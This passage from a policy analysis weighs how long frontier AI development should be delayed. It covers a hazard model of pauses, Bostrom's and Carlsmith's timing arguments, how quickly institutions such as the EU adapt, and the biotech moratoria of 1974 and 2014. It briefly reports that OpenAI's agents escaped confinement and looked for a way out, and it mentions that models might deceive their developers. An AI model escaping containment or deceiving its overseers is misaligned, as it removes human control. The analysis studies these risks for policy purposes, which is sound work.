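| 12 months | 0.493 | 0.018 | 0.511 | 40.0% |
| 12 months, research half as productive | 0.827 | 0.022 | 0.849 | 57.2% |
| 12 months, no learning | 1.386 | 0.028 | 1.414 | 75.7% |

On these assumptions, the first month of delay lowers the risk by three percentage points. Halving research productivity reduces safety about as much as halving the length of the pause. The half-productivity row keeps the risk without a delay at 75 percent, although less productive research would probably raise that risk too. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it only adds exposure.

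Waiting adds little risk here because Gan's first model is hardly dangerous. It adds 0.00235 of hazard a month, compared with 1.386 of later hazard, so a pause at the start lowers total hazard as long as research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard a month. The fitted rate is almost 50 times that. Someone who accepts the scenario but doubts the fitted rate should therefore still want a pause, but would expect it to reduce hazard by less.

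A month of delay also adds less safety if the full-speed risk is below 75 percent. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for such outcomes. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent and research is as productive as in the fit, a year's pause lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and a one-month pause lowers it by about 0.8 percentage points.

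### When no delay is long enough

Gan also asks when a regulator could promise both to keep the hazard below a ceiling and to limit every delay to 12 months. He sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

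A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would devote 20 times as much to it as usual. Because Gan assumes diminishing returns, the laboratory would learn only 2.74 times as fast. At that rate each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the fit, even 30 months at full effort is too short, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

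Those 17.2 months leave no computing power for building the final model, so a workable plan needs more productive research. In the plan Gan examines, the laboratory does only safety research for a year and then follows its original course a year late. By then it has more chips, so building the models takes a smaller share and the rest can go to safety. This plan works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the fit. At 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers receive nothing for 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

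Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce how much value customers lose to safety measures. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as in the fit, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough, provided the laboratory kept about 40 percent of its computing power on safety afterwards. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years, compared with 13 percent under the more cautious plan.

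These results come from a single-author working paper with assumed parameters. Some of them hold under different assumptions. For example, if the full-speed advance takes 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls only from 0.57 to 0.50. But if half of what researchers learn from early models is useless for the final one, the year-long plan requires research productivity above the fitted value.

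### Whether research time is productive

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and the available evidence is indirect. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can make useful repairs in a few days or weeks. But the August repairs did not prevent the September escape. Counting repairs does not show how much safer a company has become, because one remaining flaw can be enough to allow an escape.

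The rising success rate of OpenAI's agents suggests that extra months may be getting more productive as AI takes over some of the research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, considers automated alignment research crucial because human researchers are too few and too slow. He adds that the amount of time available matters even if AI does most or all of the work.

It isn't clear how much of this help carries over to safety work. A delay is supposed to allow time for work such as designing evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Researchers also have to check whatever the models produce, which uses up some of the added time.

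Published assumptions about how quickly risk falls during a delay differ widely. Bostrom treats a 10 percent annual fall in risk as moderate progress, while Gan's fitted rate is equivalent to about 64 percent a year. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Bostrom's applies to the risk of a single launch. But if the laboratory in Gan's model learned at Bostrom's moderate rate, a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 72 percent, a reduction that takes one month at Gan's own rate.

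### Early or late

Bostrom, like the AI Futures Project, thinks time is most valuable late in development. Until researchers have the system they need to make safe, they can study only its predecessors and develop methods that may not carry over. Once they have it, they can probe its behaviour in confinement and test safeguards on its weights. He expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months, followed by slower progress once the easier problems are solved.

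Some research takes years however many people work on it, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. In Gan's model, a late increase in computing power is also a poor substitute for lost months, because 20 times as much computing power less than triples the rate of learning. This is a good reason to start such research early, but a weaker reason to pause early. If researchers are already at work and their research doesn't depend on the newest models, a six-month pause gives them six more months before the dangerous model arrives, whether the pause happens now or in two years.

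The stronger case for pausing early is that a late pause can't undo the exposure from dangerous steps the laboratory has already taken, and the laboratory spends the pause with a more dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. A pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile at month 15.9, when the current model adds risk faster than research can remove it from the short period that remains.

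Gan tests how much better late research would have to be to justify delaying the start of a pause. During the 12-month pause he considers, the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, which makes learning 2.16 times as fast as usual. Pausing immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15. Starting immediately remains best even if the final model makes safety research three times as productive. If productivity does not rise but half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best start moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain. The best start moves much later, to month 9.2, only if both happen, and the pause then leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30.

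In this scenario, waiting for the best moment gains at most three points, and waiting too long can lose most of the benefit. Timing is even harder with a risk ceiling. With both changes and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. A regulator would have to recognise this window of about ten weeks with evidence on model capabilities as poor as today's.

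Gan's model may undervalue late research because it counts danger only until the final AI model arrives. If powerful AI remains dangerous after that, what researchers learn from the final AI model continues to protect people, and Gan finds that late delay does better in this case.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Unlike Gan, Bostrom takes into account the people who die during a delay. His paper considers only the interests of people alive today, and only ordinary ones such as health and length of life. He supposes that these people have 40 years left on average. He argues that a successful superintelligence could cure disease and ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

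If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. Here x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, 1,400 is the years of life people can expect if it doesn't, and 40 is the years they can expect without it. People should then accept any risk below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

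People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Let p be the chance of disaster at launch and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let d₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and d₁ the rate afterwards. Bostrom's equations imply that waiting pays as long as

p × r > (1 − p) × d₀ − d₁.

The left side is the risk that research removes in a year, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. A 40-year life expectancy gives a d₀ of 2.5 percent, and d₁ is 0.07 percent. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until p has fallen to 18.6 percent. The best wait is eight months if p starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. If p starts at 5 percent, it is best to launch at once.

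The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best wait is longest when research reduces risk at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting achieves too little. It is 9.4 years at 10 percent, then drops to 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent, because faster research finishes the work sooner.

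A more elaborate version includes the safety windfall. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the system is ready today and carries a 20 or 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the two fast periods end. For risks of 80 percent or more, it is 6.3 years, which is when the next period ends. The recommended pauses therefore depend on how long Bostrom assumes each period lasts, and he has no data on that.

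In this version, reaching the capability sooner than planned and then pausing is often best. Suppose the system is ten years away, its risk is 20 percent, and research before then lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. If people could build it immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument supports holding back a finished system but counts against delaying its training.

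He warns that pauses could go wrong in practice. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Badly designed rules could fill the added time with paperwork that does nothing about the real risks. The people affected would also disagree about timing, since the old and the seriously ill have less time to wait than the young and healthy.

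The results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are of little use for judging what would be best for humanity as a whole, because the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified from their point of view if the delays lowered the risk of extinction. In a comment under the paper's online version, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance.

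### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith compares the same costs and benefits but arrives at longer delays. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both these deaths and this risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and the higher to someone who also counts the deaths of people alive today. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve this reduction each year, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

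The death rate Bostrom assumes explains much of the disagreement. His 2.5 percent a year gives the right average life expectancy but greatly overstates how many people will die in the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is slightly under 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. With 0.75 percent in his formula and risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people alive today rises as they age, but it is still several years.

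The next table shows how many percentage points of risk the first year of delay removes, depending on the starting risk and how fast research reduces it.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

With a 20 percent risk and moderate progress, a year of delay removes two percentage points of risk, which exceeds both of Carlsmith's thresholds. With a 5 percent risk, it removes half a point, which is enough for someone who prioritises future generations but not for someone who thinks mainly of people alive today. With a 1 percent risk, the year only just breaks even for future generations. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of delay who would wait even at a risk of 1 percent or less, or who demand something like a formal proof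 of safety before development resumes.

The thresholds could move in either direction. Carlsmith expects the first years after superintelligence to remain dangerous, so launching would not remove all the other risks, and a delay would need to remove less AI risk than the simple comparison suggests. But AI models that already exist when a delay begins could make biological attacks easier during it. If the yearly risk from other causes rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, a delay would have to remove ten times as much AI risk to be worthwhile, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Carlsmith notes that this is a reason to pause earlier, before such models exist.

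These comparisons assume that people can start and stop a delay rationally and that everyone complies. Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a worldwide halt for decades, and he thinks it misleading to imagine one pause that solves the problem, after which development resumes as before. He would instead require developers to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and there would have to be a realistic way to meet it. The standard could change, for example if projects outside the agreement were catching up.

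Bostrom's work on testing supports this approach. He supposes that nobody knows how risky a new system is, and that developers test it each time research has lowered its risk by a fifth. A system with a risk of 20 percent fails such a test 20 percent of the time, so the tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even these weak tests help. In one of his scenarios, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points. A fixed delay, by contrast, is the same length whether the system is safe or dangerous.

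Anthropic's decision in January on whether to begin pretraining will be a check of this kind. To judge whether another month is worth waiting, the company would need to know both how high the risk is and how fast it is falling. Suppose two developers each estimate a 20 percent risk. The first estimated 22 percent a month ago, while the second has estimated 20 percent for the past six months. The first should keep waiting, since a drop of two percentage points a month far exceeds any of Carlsmith's thresholds. The second gains nothing from more of the same research, so it has to find a better method or decide whether to go ahead.

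## What institutions can do with added time

A developer that postpones a model can assign staff to safety work the same day. Legislators and regulators usually first need legal powers, money, and agreement among people who want different things. The delays under discussion in 2026 range from Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help with research to the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The European Union's law on AI took more than three years to pass and will take another four to apply in full.

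### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later dates in the table come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the July 2026 changes.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
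| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

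General-purpose models can do many tasks, so the category includes the frontier models that developers have been delaying. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added some during the negotiations.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties due in August 2026 by 16 months and those due in August 2027 by 12 months, because technical standards, official guidance and national supervisors were all late. It did not affect the rules on frontier models. The institutions had known about the August 2026 date for two years and still needed another 16 months, more than ten times as long as Anthropic's six-week training delay.

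Standards were the slowest part of preparing for the EU's AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023. The deadline was originally April 2025 and later became August 2026. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national officials, explains that participants from more than 20 countries have to agree on the content and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

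In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of experts should finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that some of the people drafting the standards thought this would do serious harm. The first standard, on managing the quality of AI systems, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's request (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). In late November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was still pressing for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards bodies can evidently work faster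 by consulting fewer people, so one use for added time is to avoid having to cut consultation.

The European Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, and the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress asked it to give companies "the same breathing room", as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports.

Enforcement for frontier models began on time, but the institutions involved were new. By August 2026 the Commission's AI Office had a lead scientific adviser, tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts that had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The law also required an advisory forum by August 2025, but the forum didn't adopt its rules of procedure until November 2026, more than 15 months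 later, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

American states have passed narrower laws more quickly. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect 22 months later, on 1 January 2027. It makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Illinois passed its own law in 2026, but the annual audits it requires don't start until 2028.

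Congress has passed nothing comparable. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal estimates that a federal law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to draft the rule and answer public comments. The comment is a weak source, but it is specific. As an example of fast legislation, the reader cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, which Congress passed about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. Another reader replied that Congress can pass emergency bills in days. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, about as long as Anthropic's delay, but it drew heavily on powers that the Justice Department had already sought. Congress can act within a short delay if somebody has written most of the bill beforehand.

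### Tasks for weeks, months and years

Institutions can finish some tasks in a few weeks, but others take much longer. Within weeks, a government can tell developers whom to call in an emergency or order a company to suspend a service, as Italy did with ChatGPT.

| Task | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw in open-source software | Anthropic's average repair time | 2 weeks |
| Issue an executive order | From the announcement of Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409, 2026 | 8 weeks |
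| Build a government testing team | From the appointment of a chair to the launch of the UK's institute, 2023 | 5 months |
| Amend an EU law urgently | Digital Omnibus on AI, 2025–2026 | 8 months |
| Sign testing agreements | From the announcement of the US institute to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023–2024 | 10 months |
| Pass a state law and bring it into effect | New York's RAISE Act, 2025–2027 | 22 months |
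| Negotiate a treaty | Council of Europe's convention on AI, 2022–2024 | about 2 years |
| Pass a new EU law | AI Act, 2021–2024 | 39 months |
| Produce a recognised EU standard | The standard on quality management, 2023–2026 | 41 months |

Anthropic's six weeks would be long enough only for the patch. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would also have been long enough for the executive order and the testing team, and a two-year slowdown would be long enough for everything except the last two.

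A delay adds to the time institutions already have to prepare, so it only needs to cover the shortfall. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 December 2026, a month before New York's law takes effect. A six-week delay would move the release to 12 January, after the law has taken effect. The release would still come about a year before Illinois's audits begin.

Short delays are therefore most useful when an institution has almost finished preparing. The law amending the EU AI Act almost came too late. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If it had taken a week longer, the original duties would have applied before most of the standards existed.

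Many tasks also can't start until others are finished. A regulator can't hire testers before it has a budget, and it needs those testers before it can judge a company's evidence. A six-week delay that begins while the regulator is waiting for its budget may end before the budget arrives. Ordinary procedure also takes time. Under the amending law, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

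### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a long delay won't help much if legislators don't know what to prepare for. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but know too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they can see the harm, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

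Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and watching closely for signs that they are wrong, rather than waiting for better forecasts. Publishing a model's weights is a poor choice by this standard because nobody can take them back. Selling access through the developer's own service is better, though access becomes harder to withdraw as customers come to rely on it.

The dilemma affects the two main kinds of delay differently. Postponing training prolongs the period when the model is easy to change but nobody can study it. Holding back a finished model is more promising because researchers can study it before anyone outside the company depends on it.

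Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic asked for little more than transparency in 2023 and 2024. The company expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules could have burdened companies while missing the main risks. Disclosure laws would let governments collect evidence before regulating further.

He thinks Mythos Preview has now provided the evidence, but that governments' early responses are at least a year behind AI progress. If he is right, the first year of a slowdown would only let policy catch up with the models of 2026.

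### Whether institutions need to see a release

Some people conclude that releasing models is the best way to prepare institutions. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that people and governments need time to experience new systems for themselves, and that they can adapt more easily to a series of small steps than to one large jump. Developers also learn from release, because users find mistakes and abuses that testers didn't anticipate.

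According to this argument, a delay can waste the time it creates. If legislators respond only to what they have seen, holding back a model for a year leaves them with nothing new to respond to during that year. They then face a larger jump in capability when the developer releases something.

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add duties to the AI Act for developers of such models. But national governments had agreed on their own, vaguer rules for general-purpose AI within a week of ChatGPT's release, so they must have been working on them before it. The release probably strengthened an effort that was already under way.

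Institutions can respond to a model that the public cannot use, as officials in Washington did within eight weeks in the case of Mythos Preview. A developer can therefore inform institutions while it holds back a model, through private briefings, demonstrations and outside evaluators.

Briefing legislators may work less well for dangers other than hacking. Hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate, because the people who maintain a program can check whether a reported flaw exists. It is much harder to show a legislator that a model would deceive its developer in a future situation. Briefings also come from people with something to gain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that judging the risks of automated AI research requires more than open letters and companies' private studies.

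Institutions can learn a lot from releasing a model when the harms are common and people can repair them. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, users complain, the developer changes it, and regulators learn what to look for. Nobody should use release to find out whether a model can help a terrorist make a virus, because a successful attack would kill people before any institution could respond, and a year without an attack would not show that the model was safe. Dangers like these should be studied only through restricted tests, even though such tests are a poor substitute for experience.

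### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–1976

Biologists have twice paused dangerous research to give institutions time. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, while other genetic research continued. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

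The letter asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would assess the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause had no fixed length and was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them.

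About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They replaced most of the moratorium with provisional rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. For some work, researchers would have to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The provisional rules allowed most research to proceed during the last 16 of those months.

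Critics complained that scientists had mostly been judging their own field. The organisers of Asilomar left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, and very few members of the public took part. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. The NIH guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded, so companies could ignore them. Others, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the alarm had been unnecessary.

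Some of the public debate took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1976 to suspend their riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The council appointed a board of local residents to study the question, and in February 1977 it allowed the work to resume with extra safeguards. Seven months was enough for non-specialists to reach a decision on a difficult subject, but they had only one question to consider and nearby experts willing to explain it.

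### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

Institutions also had tasks to complete during this pause. NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits. A federal advisory board used the analysis to make recommendations, which it delivered in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them. The work had no deadline and took 38 months.

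Virologists complained that the pause also halted work useful for vaccines and for tracking dangerous strains, and NIH exempted some of the affected projects. Other critics thought the pause was too narrow because it did not apply to privately funded research. Analysts could compare the risks of different experiments, but even after three years of deliberation they could not estimate how likely a disaster was, because laboratories had kept too few records of accidents.

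The new review procedure was also hard for outsiders to judge because the department did not publish the reviewers' names or deliberations. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the policy was not clear enough about which experiments needed review. The first pause did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

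### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both moratoria were easier to arrange than a slowdown in AI. The researchers depended heavily on public money, so a funder could enforce its rules by refusing grants, whereas AI companies are funded by investors and customers. The biologists of 1974 had no products on the market, and a laboratory that waited risked losing a discovery to a rival, but an AI company that delays its best model can lose billions of dollars in sales.

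Biologists could also describe the experiments they wanted to stop, but AI developers train a model for general ability and find out afterwards what it can do. So a rule against training models that hack well might cover all the most capable models. Containment is also different because OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which a weakened bacterium doesn't do.

Past moratoria are useful mainly as evidence of how institutions use added time. The Asilomar process produced provisional rules for recombinant DNA research in seven months, about as long as the AI pause proposed in 2023. But its participants already agreed on much of the science, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger.

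### What makes added time usable

Berg's letter told a particular agency what to do, while the 2023 open letter on AI listed far more work without saying which agency should do it or who would pay. Six months could easily have passed before anyone settled those questions.

In response to the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, IFP proposed 23 preparatory measures and said who should carry out each one. For instance, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, less than a tenth of what some single pretraining runs may cost by 2027. Congress and the health agencies would invest in defences against biological attacks. IFP chose measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research, so governments could start on them whether or not AI is delayed.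 If a delay came later, staff would already be trained and could use the added time at once.

A list of who is responsible for each task is only a proposal until those named agree and have funding. The EU's amending law says that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent experts, but it leaves the amount of funding to the ordinary budget process. A six-week delay can help an agency that already has money and is waiting for a model to test, but it can't produce a budget that legislators set once a year.

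Agencies also need evidence that companies might prefer to keep private. Uuk reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of their safety incidents, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. In an open letter, three civil-society groups and several researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, regulators could spend months of added time reading documents they can't verify.

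Outside evaluators can do some of the checking, but their access is mostly voluntary. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's proposal point out that a company could withdraw access just when the findings become damaging. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's books, and AI evaluators would need a similar right before a government could rely on them during a delay.

Officials can also make some decisions in advance. IFP suggests specifying which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power to safety research or to serving customers. Without a threshold set in advance, officials might spend a delay arguing about whether it was necessary. IFP also fears that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a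 broad ban on new data centres.

How a delay ends affects how people use the time. The Commission originally wanted the postponed high-risk duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates put pressure on the standards writers and let companies plan, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready. A delay that lasts until the standards and support are ready avoids this problem, but it gives anyone who likes the delay a reason to work slowly.

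Berg's group left the length of the pause open but called for a meeting within months. The gain-of-function pause had no such date and lasted more than five times as long as the wait for the Asilomar meeting. Two cases are too few to prove that the meeting explains the difference in length, but setting a review date takes little effort. At the review, anyone who wanted more time would have to say which task was unfinished, who was working on it and how much longer they needed.

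## How rivals respond, alone and under agreements

A regulator that counts on one company's delay for six more weeks may not get them if another company releases a similar model in the meantime. In the invented example, developer A releases its model on day 60 and rival B releases a similar one on day 120. If A trains 42 days later, it releases on day 102, and the regulator gets the full six weeks only if B doesn't release before then.

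### Four responses to a delay

B can carry on as planned, speed up, slow down because it has less to copy, or match A's delay. In the table, speeding up is assumed to save B 20 days, and having less to copy is assumed to delay it by 15 days.

| B's response | B releases | Gap between the releases |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | day 120 | A leads by 18 days |
| Speeds up | day 100 | B leads by 2 days |
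| Has less to copy | day 135 | A leads by 33 days |
| Matches the delay | day 162 | A leads by 60 days |

When company A delays, its rival B will probably keep to its own schedule if it doesn't know about the delay, or if that schedule depends mainly on B's own chips and data. B may speed up if it sees a chance to overtake A, since the company with the best model attracts customers, staff and investors more easily.

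When the leading AI developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too, even if they don't choose to. They read the leader's research, train their models on its models' answers (a practice called distillation) and sometimes steal its methods, so they have less to work with when it stops. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies for this reason. It also thinks China might match the slowdown, because the Chinese government wants AI to be safe too.

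Companies sometimes match each other's safety practices without any agreement, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up weeks of its lead, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause by itself. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company had hoped its original pledge would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened.

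Amodei also concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are still woefully inadequate.

A company acting by itself can either slow down only while it remains ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or accept falling behind, which he calls "dropping out of the race". A company that drops out can still publish safety research that helps the others. Burning a lead gives a company only as much time as its lead over its rivals, and if every company races to build a lead, perhaps none will have much of one.

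### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

There are two ways to measure a lead. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped now. If the follower relies on copying, the catch-up time is longer than the raw lead, because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy.

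Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that advances at speed a through its own research. Diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, also closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. The follower's total speed is therefore a + δG. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A large u means the follower's progress has come mostly from diffusion from the leader.

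Suppose the follower is six months behind, is keeping pace, and gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. Measured in months of the follower's usual progress, G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 0.133. Then u is 4 and T* is about 12 months, twice the raw lead. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest, mostly through its own research.

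If the leader instead stops for six weeks and then resumes its old pace, the gap in this example falls from 6 to about 4.7. It then slowly widens again, because a closer follower has less to copy and moves more slowly than the leader. The leader regains half of the lost lead in about five months.

Gan chose his numbers to fit the AI Futures Project's estimates, which put the raw American lead over China at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. In his full model, where progress accelerates, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

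Amodei's estimates of a few months between American companies and at most 6 to 12 months over Chinese models are raw leads. If the lead between American companies is three months, a rival that did all its own research would also need three months to catch up, and a six-week delay would use up almost half of that time. The same delay would use up about 12 percent of a 12-month catch-up time. So if Anthropic delays alone, it risks a much larger share of its lead over its American rivals than the US risks of its lead over China.

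The 12-month figure is uncertain because nobody has measured how much Chinese companies depend on copying. Gan finds that the follower would catch up in 7.6 months if copying supplied 41 percent of its progress instead of 81 percent, and in six months if it copied nothing. The follower in his main example also does only about as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power. That seems low for the whole Chinese industry, so 12 months may be too long.

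Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Heavy copying could explain how the laboratories stay close with less computing power, but so could better use of their chips.

thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier forward by itself. Gan's model supports this distinction. Once his follower overtakes, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research moves at only 13 percent of the pace the leader could manage from the same position.

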